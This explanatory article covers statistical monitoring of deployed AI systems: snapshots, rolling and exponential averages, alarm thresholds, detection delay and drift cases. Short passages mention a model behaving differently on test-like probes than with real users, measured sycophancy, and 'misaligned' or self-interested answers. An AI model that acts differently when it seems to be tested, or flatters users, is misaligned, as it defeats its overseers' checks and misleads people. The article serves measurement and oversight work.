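# Rolling and point-in-time measurement windows for monitoring deployed AI behaviour

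## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system over time

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a coding assistant, or a language model that other companies access through a programming interface (API). Developers test most of these systems before release, and monitoring starts afterwards. Monitoring a system means repeatedly measuring the same behaviour, such as how often it gives wrong answers or omits legal notices, to find out whether that behaviour has changed.

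An operator can measure a deployed system with snapshots or a rolling window. A snapshot is a single reading from one moment or one short, separate period, such as the result of a quarterly audit. A rolling window covers the most recent period of a fixed length, such as the past seven days on an error-rate dashboard. Each day new data enter, old data leave, and the operator recalculates the figure. If a fault begins the day after a quarterly audit, it can last three months before anyone measures it. The weekly error rate starts to change within a day, though at first most of its data still predate the fault. An operator who checks it every morning also has many more chances to mistake random variation for a real change.

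Nobody has settled how often to measure. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium, and they reviewed 87 papers. (The document gives total attendance as over 250, but its own three figures add up to 216.) From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

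- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

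How often to monitor a system is among the open questions. Attendees asked whether monitoring should follow the calendar or respond to particular events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked how to establish a performance baseline and how far a system may depart from it before someone has to act. Because the document records what practitioners said, it is good evidence that they lack a rule for how often to monitor, but it doesn't test any particular rule.

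### From a behaviour to a number

A grader measures a behaviour by applying a rule to each interaction and recording a score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader may be a person, a simple program or a second AI model. The average of the scores over a period is the rate.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, represents interaction number $t$ as a triple $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ is the response, and $U_t$ is any feedback that follows from the user or a tool. A function maps the interaction and the history before it to a score $S_t$. The history is included because a reply can be fine on its own but wrong given what the user said three turns earlier. Successive scores may also depend on one another, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results into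 later prompts.

Graders make mistakes, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. That rise can't be interpreted without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ. Kaplan therefore runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. In his experiments on two small models, most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. A judge's steady bias largely cancels in a comparison over time, but not if the operator changes the judge halfway through.

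### Probe sets and live samples

A probe set is a fixed list of test questions that the operator gives the system repeatedly. Because the questions stay the same, a change in who uses the system cannot affect the result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number is prime. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

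A probe set can be very small if the only question is whether anything changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its reply. Those probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers tested whether the averages had shifted. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 US cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method is sensitive, but a shift in these probabilities does not show whether the answers got better or worse, or whether any user would notice.

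A live sample consists of real interactions that the operator draws from use and has graded afterwards. Only the sampling method and the grading rule stay constant, while the questions depend on what people ask. The resulting rate describes what users actually encounter, including any effect of changes in the users themselves. It is harder to obtain because nobody wrote an answer key for these questions in advance and privacy rules may restrict who can read them. According to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, correct labels after deployment are also often late, expensive or missing.

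Probe sets look like tests, so a model that behaves differently on test-like questions can pass the probes while real users see different behaviour. Kaplan checked for this and found that his most test-like probes drifted no less than the others, though he could not rule the problem out. Probe data and live data work best together. If the live rate falls while the probe results hold steady, the operator should look first at the users, the conversation context, or a fault that the probes don't cover.

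### Why the rate changes

Drift is a change over time in the rate of a behaviour, whatever its cause. The most obvious cause is a new model under an old name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the API name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Only two of the nine model providers they examined publish a central list showing which dated version each such name currently points to. (Providers call a fixed, dated version of a model a "snapshot", which has nothing to do with a snapshot as a measurement.)

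A deployed model's behaviour can change a lot over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API tests of ChatGPT-5 from August, taken from an earlier benchmark project called SpiralBench, with API tests from October. In August the model showed roughly ten times more negative behaviours, such as sycophancy, than positive ones. In October the ratio had reversed. A real change in ChatGPT-5 is a likelier explanation than a difference in test procedure, because ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months.

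A fault in the infrastructure that serves a model can also change its behaviour, even when the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's language models, went to the wrong type of server. The fault began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of requests. The share grew after a routine load-balancing change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests also made the fault harder to detect. In the first weeks, even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall success rate could have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

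A changed prompt or tool is a third cause. Most products place a standing set of instructions, the system prompt, before whatever the user writes. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reported a 3% drop in quality and said the company's evaluations were too narrow to detect it. The rate can also change without any change to the system if users begin to make harder or riskier requests.

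The last cause is less familiar. Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many sessions, keep notes between sessions, and these notes change while the model's weights stay frozen. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure what happens then. They generated artificial histories of 50 sessions, planted facts in them, and at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50 put a fixed probe set to the agent. They distinguish four mechanisms:

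- compression: the agent rewrites its notes and drops details it will need later
- interference: similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one
- revision: a value changes, but the agent answers with the old one
- maintenance: an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that keeps the notes, removes knowledge it had

With GPT-4o-mini as the model, a memory that was repeatedly summarised had lost 88% of the planted facts by session 50. A memory that stored the whole history and searched it lost none, yet accuracy on those stored facts fell by 37 percentage points. The agent seldom declined to answer, and it increasingly gave values that belonged to someone else. The instructions asked for a bare value, which discourages an agent from saying that it doesn't know. Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when they asked for the same facts indirectly, through a task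 such as writing an email to "my gym", than when they asked outright, so direct probes probably overstate an agent's performance in use.

Because the histories are artificial, the losses may differ in size in real deployments. Even so, an operator who runs the probe set on a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory will miss this kind of drift entirely.

### A running example and the error of a rate

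Suppose an assistant holds 100,000 conversations a day, and its operator monitors three behaviours. Graders mark 200 answers a day for accuracy. A program checks 1,000 conversations a day for a required disclosure, such as a statement that the user is talking to an AI. A screen checks every conversation for severe safety violations.

| Behaviour | Examined each day | Usual rate | Failures expected each day |
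|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 200 answers | 90% correct | 20 |
| Required disclosure | 1,000 conversations | missing in 2% | 20 |
| Severe violation | all 100,000 conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A day's reading differs from the true rate by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of the difference. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent observations it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

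For accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of daily readings will fall within two standard errors of the true value, between roughly 86% and 94%. An assistant that has not changed could easily score 92% on Monday and 88% on Tuesday. If the 3% that InfoQ reported means three percentage points, a fall of that size is only 1.4 standard errors on one day's sample. Quadrupling the sample halves the error. An operator can also solve the formula for the sample size needed to detect a change of a given size.

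The formula assumes independent observations. When observations are correlated, as they often are, the true error is larger than the formula gives. Kaplan words each of 30 questions in six ways, which makes 180 probes, but treats only the 30 questions as independent because the answers to six versions of one question tend to agree. Failures in live data can cluster too. In the 2025 routing fault, a user who had once reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so ten bad answers might come from one user.

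### Baselines, alarms and delay

To call a reading high or low, the operator needs a baseline, an earlier rate or period to compare it with. In the example, the baseline accuracy is 90%. The operator also needs a rule for when to act. A simple rule is to raise an alarm on any day when 29 or more of the 200 graded answers are wrong, which is about two standard errors worse than the baseline.

Such a rule can make the two errors of a statistical test that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes. It can report a change that did not happen, which is a false alarm, or miss one that did. If answers are independent, the rule above raises a false alarm for an unchanged assistant on just under 3% of days, or about once every five weeks. A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a stated size. On any one day, the rule has a 61% chance of detecting a drop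 in accuracy to 85%, and about a 16% chance of detecting a drop to 88%.

Detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm it causes. With a fresh sample every day, the larger drop triggers an alarm after one or two readings on average, and the smaller drop after about six. An operator who instead graded a fresh sample of 200 answers once a quarter would have the same power at each reading, but six readings would take a year and a half.

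Xie gathers all of this into one expression. Write $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ for the stream of scores that the operator monitors. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

which is the first moment at which a detection statistic $W_t$, calculated from the scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. In the simplest model the scores follow one distribution until an unknown time $\kappa$ and another one afterwards. An alarm before $\kappa$ is false, and after it the delay is $\tau - \kappa$. Raising $b$ makes false alarms rarer and delays longer. Xie's article is a discussion piece without experiments, so it does not establish which statistic suits which kind of failure. It does make the two schemes easy to compare. For a rolling window, $W_t$ depends on the scores from the latest stretch of fixed length, and the operator recalculates it as each new score or each new day's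 batch arrives. For a snapshot, $W_t$ depends only on the scores from one separate period, and the operator calculates it once, when the period ends.

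## Point-in-time snapshots

A snapshot estimates how often a system behaves in a certain way at one time, in one set-up, according to one grader. Suppose the operator of the running example grades 200 answers on March 1 and finds 180 of them correct. The estimate is 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. This estimate is for March 1, and is evidence about March 20 only if the operator has some other reason to believe the assistant stayed the same.

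The result of a snapshot depends on the test set-up as well as the date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used the same 14 conversation openers to test ChatGPT-4o through the API and on the chat website. Human graders scored negative behaviours about 1.7 times as high through the API as on the website. Most people use the website, so an API snapshot alone would have overstated the negative behaviour they encounter.

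Chance enters a snapshot in two ways. Questions differ in difficulty, so another equally good set of 200 would give a slightly different score. A language model can also answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the measured score $\hat\mu$ as the sum of the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

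Here $n$ is the number of questions, $x$ is a question's average score over many attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its score from one attempt to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part due to the choice of questions "data noise" and the part due to varying answers "prediction noise". Neither is negligible. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing such tests, when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

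### Comparing two snapshots

If two snapshots use separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For two samples of 200 answers at 90% accuracy, that is 3.0 points. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% significance level, needs the change to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example this means a fall of 10 points, from 90% to 80%, because the standard error grows a little as accuracy falls. A drop to 85% would escape detection about two times in three. (The daily alarm rule described earlier detects that drop 61% of the time, but only because it looks for falls alone and treats the 90% baseline as known exactly.)

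A significant difference between two snapshots shows that the rate changed, but not when it changed, whether it changed once or several times, or why. If an assistant got worse on day 5 and recovered on day 25, snapshots taken before the decline and after the recovery can give the same two readings as for an assistant that never changed.

An operator with a probe set can get much more out of the same number of answers by comparing them question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Wang explains the idea with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the 10-point gap is stronger evidence. Miller gives the saving exactly:

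$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

Questions that were hard in March are mostly still hard in June, so the covariance is positive and the variance shrinks. When prediction noise is absent and the scores vary equally at both times, the share of the variance removed equals the correlation between them. (Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

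When each answer is either right or wrong, only the questions whose result flipped provide evidence of a change. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 questions in March and 84% on the same questions in June. If the operator treats the two runs as separate samples, the 6-point fall is 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant. Now suppose the operator compares the runs question by question and finds that 14 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

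Wang measured the gain on real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with a model that solves half of them requires a difference of about 11 points for significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models. Two readings of one system should be more alike, so an operator might expect to gain at least as much.

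Repeated answers are particularly useful for detecting change. If the system hasn't changed, every question has the same true average at both times, so any difference between the two scores comes from prediction noise. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the standard error from that noise. Data noise also matters if the operator wants to estimate how large the change is on questions outside the probe set.

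Live samples can't be paired in this way because users ask different things each month, but an operator who is allowed to store real prompts can turn some of them into a probe set. Pairing alone is also not enough for a long series of snapshots, because twelve monthly readings make 66 possible pairs, and some will differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to more than two sets of scores. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, he found that claims that one model was better than another held up only after he accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

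### The blind interval

The blind interval is the time between consecutive snapshots, when the operator collects no data. Its effect is easiest to see if each snapshot is instantaneous and detects every change present at that moment.

Let the snapshots be $T$ days apart, and let a lasting change begin $u$ days after one of them, with every value of $u$ between 0 and $T$ equally likely. The next reading comes $T-u$ days later, so the average wait is

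$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-u)\,du = \frac{T}{2}$$

With a snapshot every 30 days, the average wait is 15 days and the longest is 30. The assistant in the running example holds 1.5 million conversations in 15 days.

Snapshots can miss a temporary fault entirely. If snapshots are $T$ days apart and a fault lasts $d$ days, with $d$ shorter than $T$, a snapshot catches the fault only if the fault begins within the $d$ days before it, which has probability $d/T$. With monthly snapshots, the probability of catching a three-day fault is 3/30, so the operator misses it 90% of the time. The system-prompt change that made Claude's code worse in April 2026 lasted four days, and monthly snapshots would have missed a fault of that length 87% of the time.

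Real snapshots also miss changes that are present. If each reading has power $\pi$, the average number of readings up to the first detection is $1/\pi$, and the average delay becomes

$$T\left(\frac{1}{\pi} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the operator takes a snapshot every 30 days and applies the earlier alarm rule, 29 or more wrong answers out of 200. A lasting fall in accuracy to 85% then takes 34 days to detect on average. A lasting fall to 88% takes nearly six months, because each snapshot has only a 16% chance of detecting it. A three-day fall to 85% has a 10% chance of coinciding with a snapshot, and that snapshot has a 61% chance of detecting it, so the overall chance of detection is about 6%.

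### Choosing when to measure

Measuring more often shortens the blind interval in direct proportion.

| Days between snapshots | Average wait after a lasting change | Three-day faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 days | 97% |
| 30 | 15 days | 90% |
| 7 | 3.5 days | 57% |
| 3 | 1.5 days | 0% |
| 1 | half a day | 0% |

The table assumes that the extra snapshots are as precise as the old ones, which means paying for more graded answers. An operator who can afford 6,000 graded answers a month can spend them on one snapshot with a standard error of 0.4 points or on 30 daily snapshots with a standard error of 2.1 points each. The monthly snapshot can reveal a two-point fall that no single daily snapshot would reliably show, but the daily snapshots can reveal a large fall within a day or two.

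Random timing prevents a regular schedule of checks from repeatedly missing a fault that recurs at regular times. Suppose an assistant fails every Sunday, when the servers run a maintenance job, and the operator tests it on the first Tuesday of each month. The operator will never see the failure. Twelve checks on random days of the week have an 84% chance of including at least one Sunday. Unpredictable timing also makes it harder for a supplier to prepare for an inspection. However, it lengthens the average wait between the start of a fault and the next check. If the operator picks one random moment in each 30-day block, the average wait rises from 15 days to 17.5, and the longest is almost 60 days because an early check in one block may be followed by a late one in the next. The chance of missing a three-day fault stays at about 90%.

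An event-triggered check follows something that could have changed the system, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or a move to other servers. For changes that the operator makes, the wait shrinks to the time it takes to run the test, and the operator can often test before users see the new version. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends this kind of regression testing (repeating tests that the previous version passed) for general office assistants whose models and memories keep changing. It is a framework paper and does not measure how much the practice helps. If a share $q$ of lasting changes comes with an event that the operator knows about, and the operator tests at once and detects them, the average wait across all changes falls to $(1-q)T/2$. With monthly snapshots and $q = 0.8$, the average wait is three days.

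The weakness of event-triggered checks is that outside customers often don't know when the event has happened. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, told a reporter that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Slow changes, such as an agent's notes deteriorating over 50 sessions or a gradual shift in what users ask, have no triggering event at all. Event-triggered checks therefore need to be supplemented with regularly scheduled ones.

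A small test can trigger a larger one. The hourly one-letter requests described earlier could do this. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) offer another method for models that customers can reach only through an API. They had each model write batches of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features of the text such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They then checked whether the batches differed using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions rather than their averages. The method could tell language models apart without a benchmark. But most of the models they compared were separate products of quite different ability, so it is less clear that the method would detect a small adjustment to one model.

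### What changed between March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two snapshots is Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI offered March 2023 and June 2023 versions of each through its API. The researchers gave both versions the same questions on eight tasks, with the default system prompt and a low-randomness setting. The design is still a good one, and the dispute that followed shows how easily people can misread a pair of snapshots.

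The changes were large and went in both directions.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey: gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems: code ran as given | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
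| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the task of telling prime numbers from composite ones, where GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51%, GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Comparing two average scores can miss changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, so the figures imply that between about 4% and 8% of the questions went from right to wrong, and up to 4% went from wrong to right. A newly wrong answer would matter to a hospital that relied on it, even if the average had barely moved.

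Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be due to chance. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, and the answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of its opinions changed, which is more than randomness can explain.

In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. GPT-4's accuracy on that set fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many readers concluded that it had lost the ability to do the mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this interpretation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".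 In their view, neither version had really worked through the divisions. The model's default answer had changed, and its accuracy appeared to collapse because the original test contained only primes.

The later version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites, partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version of the model answered "composite" 99.7% of the time, which gives a score of about 50% on a balanced set regardless of its ability. But the March version scored 84%, well above guessing. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, more than half of which are even.

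The programming result is a clearer case. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran when a program submitted it unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later stripped the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

The snapshots showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost a capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor raised the general problem of whether a test measures something about the model or something about the prompt. Whether a capability has been lost matters less for monitoring than for science. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically had a broken product in June, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effect on users can be much the same whether or not a capability is lost. The distinction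 does matter for the repair, since a new prompt may be enough if only the behaviour has changed.

### One name, two months apart

Chen and colleagues compared versions with dates in their names, while *LLM Spirals of Delusion* includes a comparison under one unchanged API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. The first tests came from SpiralBench in mid-August, and the researchers ran their own in early October. In both, a second language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is open to strange ideas, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. The researchers kept only the 14 of SpiralBench's 30 openers that they had also used, and compared scores from a GPT-5 grader.

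The reversal in the balance between negative and positive behaviours was measured in only 14 conversations, which varied a good deal. But it is probably too large to be explained by ordinary variation, and the human graders' October scores also show more positive than negative behaviour, at 5.1 against 2.0 per turn.

Two readings can't show whether the model changed in one step or several, or whether it changed in August or late September. The researchers conclude that safety testing is practically pointless, since a model may differ the next day from the one that was tested. That goes further than their data, which show one large change in about seven weeks, while ChatGPT-4o stayed roughly the same over that period. The data do show that nobody can reliably say how long a test result for a model name like this one stays valid.

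### How large a change could be hidden

A snapshot that shows no change is hard to interpret unless the operator knows which changes the test could have detected. Kaplan built his instrument, published in October 2026, to provide this information. He first ran the null test described earlier on 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model declines extra access that it doesn't need, two samples of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval around the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

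The next step is to state the resolution, which Kaplan calls the minimum detectable drift. It is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 independent questions on self-interest, the results were:

- about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasons before answering, because it gives the aligned answer around 95% of the time and so varies little
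- 6.5 to 8 points for the same model with reasoning switched off
- 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase

With a set of 35 harmful requests, each asked in only one wording, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, depending on the set-up. Kaplan would need between 50 and 140 questions to detect a 5-point change in the noisier set-ups. Changes in low rates require even larger samples. Detecting the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% mentioned earlier takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

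When a comparison finds no significant difference, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. A version of Qwen trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful scored 1.2 points lower on alignment than a version trained on correct advice. This difference was not significant, and the equivalence bound was ±3 points. For some of the Llama comparisons, he could not rule out a change of 5 points, so he claims only that he detected no difference. By the same calculation, if two samples of 200 live answers in the running example are both 90% accurate, the operator can say that accuracy has not moved by more than about 5 points, but not that it has stayed the same.

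Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions the operator tested. With reasoning switched off, the same three-quarters-harmful version of Qwen scored 30 points lower on alignment than its counterpart. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest change the instrument can detect.

Kaplan's figures come from two small open models, and he created the drift himself by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). He did not test closed models or updates by a provider, so 30 questions may not give the same resolution for a commercial assistant. The procedure is easier to apply elsewhere than the figures, because any operator can run the null test on its own system by asking the questions twice.

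### Where snapshots work better

Snapshots are better than rolling windows for testing whether a release caused a change. If the old and new versions are both available, the operator can put the same questions to both on the same day and the same servers. Users, season and grader are then identical, and the version is the main remaining difference. A 30-day rolling window still includes answers from the old version for a month after the release, and any change in users during that month also affects the result.

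A third version can narrow the cause further. Kaplan trained one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change a model regardless of what the examples contain. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct advice alone. He had not planned that comparison in advance, so the figure is tentative, but with only a before-and-after test he would have attributed that drop to the harmful examples too.

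Snapshots also suit tests that take a lot of labour or computing time. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants copied messages by hand between the simulated user and the ChatGPT website, and two people graded each of the study's 1,120 replies. Doing this every day would be impractical. Dima and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks can take thousands of hours of computing time on specialised chips. It makes sense to run such tests at releases and at long intervals, and to use less demanding measurements in between.

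Certification needs a snapshot because a regulator or customer wants to know whether a particular version met a particular standard, and later data from a different version cannot show that. The certificate should give the dated version, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the largest shortfall the test could have missed. If the version, system prompt or reasoning setting changes, the operator needs a new test, even when the model's name in the API is the same.

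## Rolling windows

An operator who uses a rolling window takes a sample every day, so there is no blind interval between measurements. In the running example, the operator might report average accuracy over the past seven days. The disadvantage is that this average can differ a good deal from the assistant's accuracy today.

Let $y_t$ be the share of graded answers that are correct on day $t$. The rolling average over $w$ days is

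$$R_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} y_{t-i}$$

This formula gives each day the same weight. If the number of graded answers varies from day to day, the operator can instead give each answer the same weight by dividing the number of correct answers in the window by the number of graded ones. For example, if 80% of 50 answers are correct on Sunday and 90% of 200 are correct on Monday, the average of the two days is 85%, but 88% of all the answers are correct.

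Windows of 7 or 28 days, unlike windows of 10 or 30, always contain the same number of weekend days, so a regular difference between weekday and weekend users does not make the average rise and fall.

### Other ways to average past readings

Tumbling windows are back-to-back periods that do not overlap, such as calendar months. The average for period number $j$ is

$$T_j = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=(j-1)w+1}^{jw} y_t$$

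Like a rolling window, a series of tumbling windows uses every day's data. But the operator gets a new figure only once per period, and each day counts towards only one figure.

A running total since launch, or cumulative average, never drops old data:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i$$

An average over all data since deployment estimates the long-run rate well if nothing changes. It is poor at detecting changes because the longer the system has been running, the less each new day can move the average.

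An exponentially weighted average combines today's reading with yesterday's average:

$$E_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$$

The operator chooses $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.25$, today's reading has a weight of 25%, yesterday's about 19%, and the one before that 14%. Old readings never leave the average, but their weight shrinks towards zero.

A fair comparison between an exponentially weighted average and a rolling one requires equal random error. If daily readings are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, a $w$-day rolling average has variance $\sigma^2/w$, and the variance of an exponentially weighted average with weight $\lambda$ on the newest reading approaches $\sigma^2\lambda/(2-\lambda)$. These are equal when $\lambda = 2/(w+1)$, so a 7-day window corresponds to $\lambda = 0.25$.

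The table shows how many percentage points each average falls after true accuracy drops by three points, ignoring random variation. The running total starts with a year of earlier data.

| Days since the drop | 7-day rolling | 28-day rolling | Exponential, $\lambda = 0.25$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
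| 14 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 28 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.21 |

### Response to a sudden change

The figures for the rolling windows follow from counting days. Suppose accuracy is steady at $p$ and then falls by $d$. After $k$ days, with $k$ no greater than $w$, the window contains $k$ days at the new rate and $w-k$ days at the old one. Its expected value is

$$\frac{(w-k)\,p + k\,(p-d)}{w} = p - \frac{dk}{w}$$

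The average has therefore moved by $dk/w$. It moves at a constant rate and reflects the whole change only after $w$ days, when the last of the old data has left the window.

Whether the operator notices a drop in accuracy depends on the alarm threshold. Suppose the baseline is 90% and the operator raises an alarm when the average is three standard errors below it. With 200 answers a day, the standard error is 2.12 percentage points for a single day, and averaging over $w$ days divides it by $\sqrt{w}$. The table shows when the expected average crosses the alarm threshold if accuracy falls to 87% or only to 89%.

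| Window | Standard error | Alarm line | Fall to 87% | Fall to 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.12 points | 83.6% | never | never |
| 7 days | 0.80 points | 87.6% | after 5.6 days | never |
| 28 days | 0.40 points | 88.8% | after 11.2 days | never |

Since the operator recalculates once a day, the crossings show up at the sixth and twelfth readings. The 28-day window takes twice as long as the 7-day window because its average moves a quarter as fast and has half as far to go. In general, with $\sigma$ as the standard error of one day's reading, the crossing comes after

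$$k = \frac{3\sigma\sqrt{w}}{d}$$

days, provided that this is no more than $w$. If it is more than $w$, the window has already filled with new data and the expected average stops short of the line.

The condition amounts to $w \ge (3\sigma/d)^2$, which gives the shortest window that can register a fall of a given size. This is 4.5 days for a three-point fall and 40.5 days for a one-point fall. To register a one-point fall in accuracy, an operator can either lengthen the window to 41 days and wait about that long, or keep the 28-day window and grade 290 answers a day instead of 200, which is just enough.

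"Never" in the table means that the expected average does not cross the line, but an actual reading can still cross it by chance. After a fall to 87%, a single day's sample has about a 9% chance of crossing its line, so an operator who looks only at daily readings would wait about eleven days on average for an alarm. The 7-day average has a 38% chance of being past its line on the fifth day and a 57% chance on the sixth. After a one-point fall, the 28-day average is past its line on about three days in ten once the window contains only new data. An alarm would therefore probably come eventually, but the operator could not predict when.

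An exponentially weighted average with the same random error as the rolling window does about as well as the 7-day window and better than the 28-day one. After the three-point fall, it crosses the line in 5.6 days when matched to the 7-day window and 7.2 days when matched to the 28-day window, because it gives the newest readings the most weight.

Tumbling windows are slower to show a change because the operator sees a figure only at the end of each period, and if the fall came late in that period, most of the data predate it. If a change is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait is the crossing time $k$ plus half a period. For the three-point fall, the average wait is 9.1 days with weekly periods and 25.2 days with 28-day periods. Recalculating a rolling window daily adds half a day for the same reason.

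### Shared data

Consecutive 7-day windows have six of their seven days in common, and consecutive 28-day windows have 27 of 28. If the daily readings are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two rolling averages calculated $j$ days apart is

$$\frac{w-j}{w}$$

for $j$ up to $w$. Today's 7-day average and yesterday's have a correlation of 0.86, and only averages at least seven days apart are independent.

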